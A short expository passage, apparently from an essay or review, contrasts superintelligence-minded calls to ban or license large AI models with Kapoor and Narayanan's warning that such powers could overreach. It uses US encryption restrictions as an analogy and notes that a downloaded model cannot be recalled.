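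The two sides disagree more seriously over restrictions. Someone who expects a superintelligence may want to ban downloadable models or license every large one. Kapoor and Narayanan think such powers would keep growing and would do a lot of damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It later lifted most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But a government that lifted the limits too early could still have changed its policy, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.
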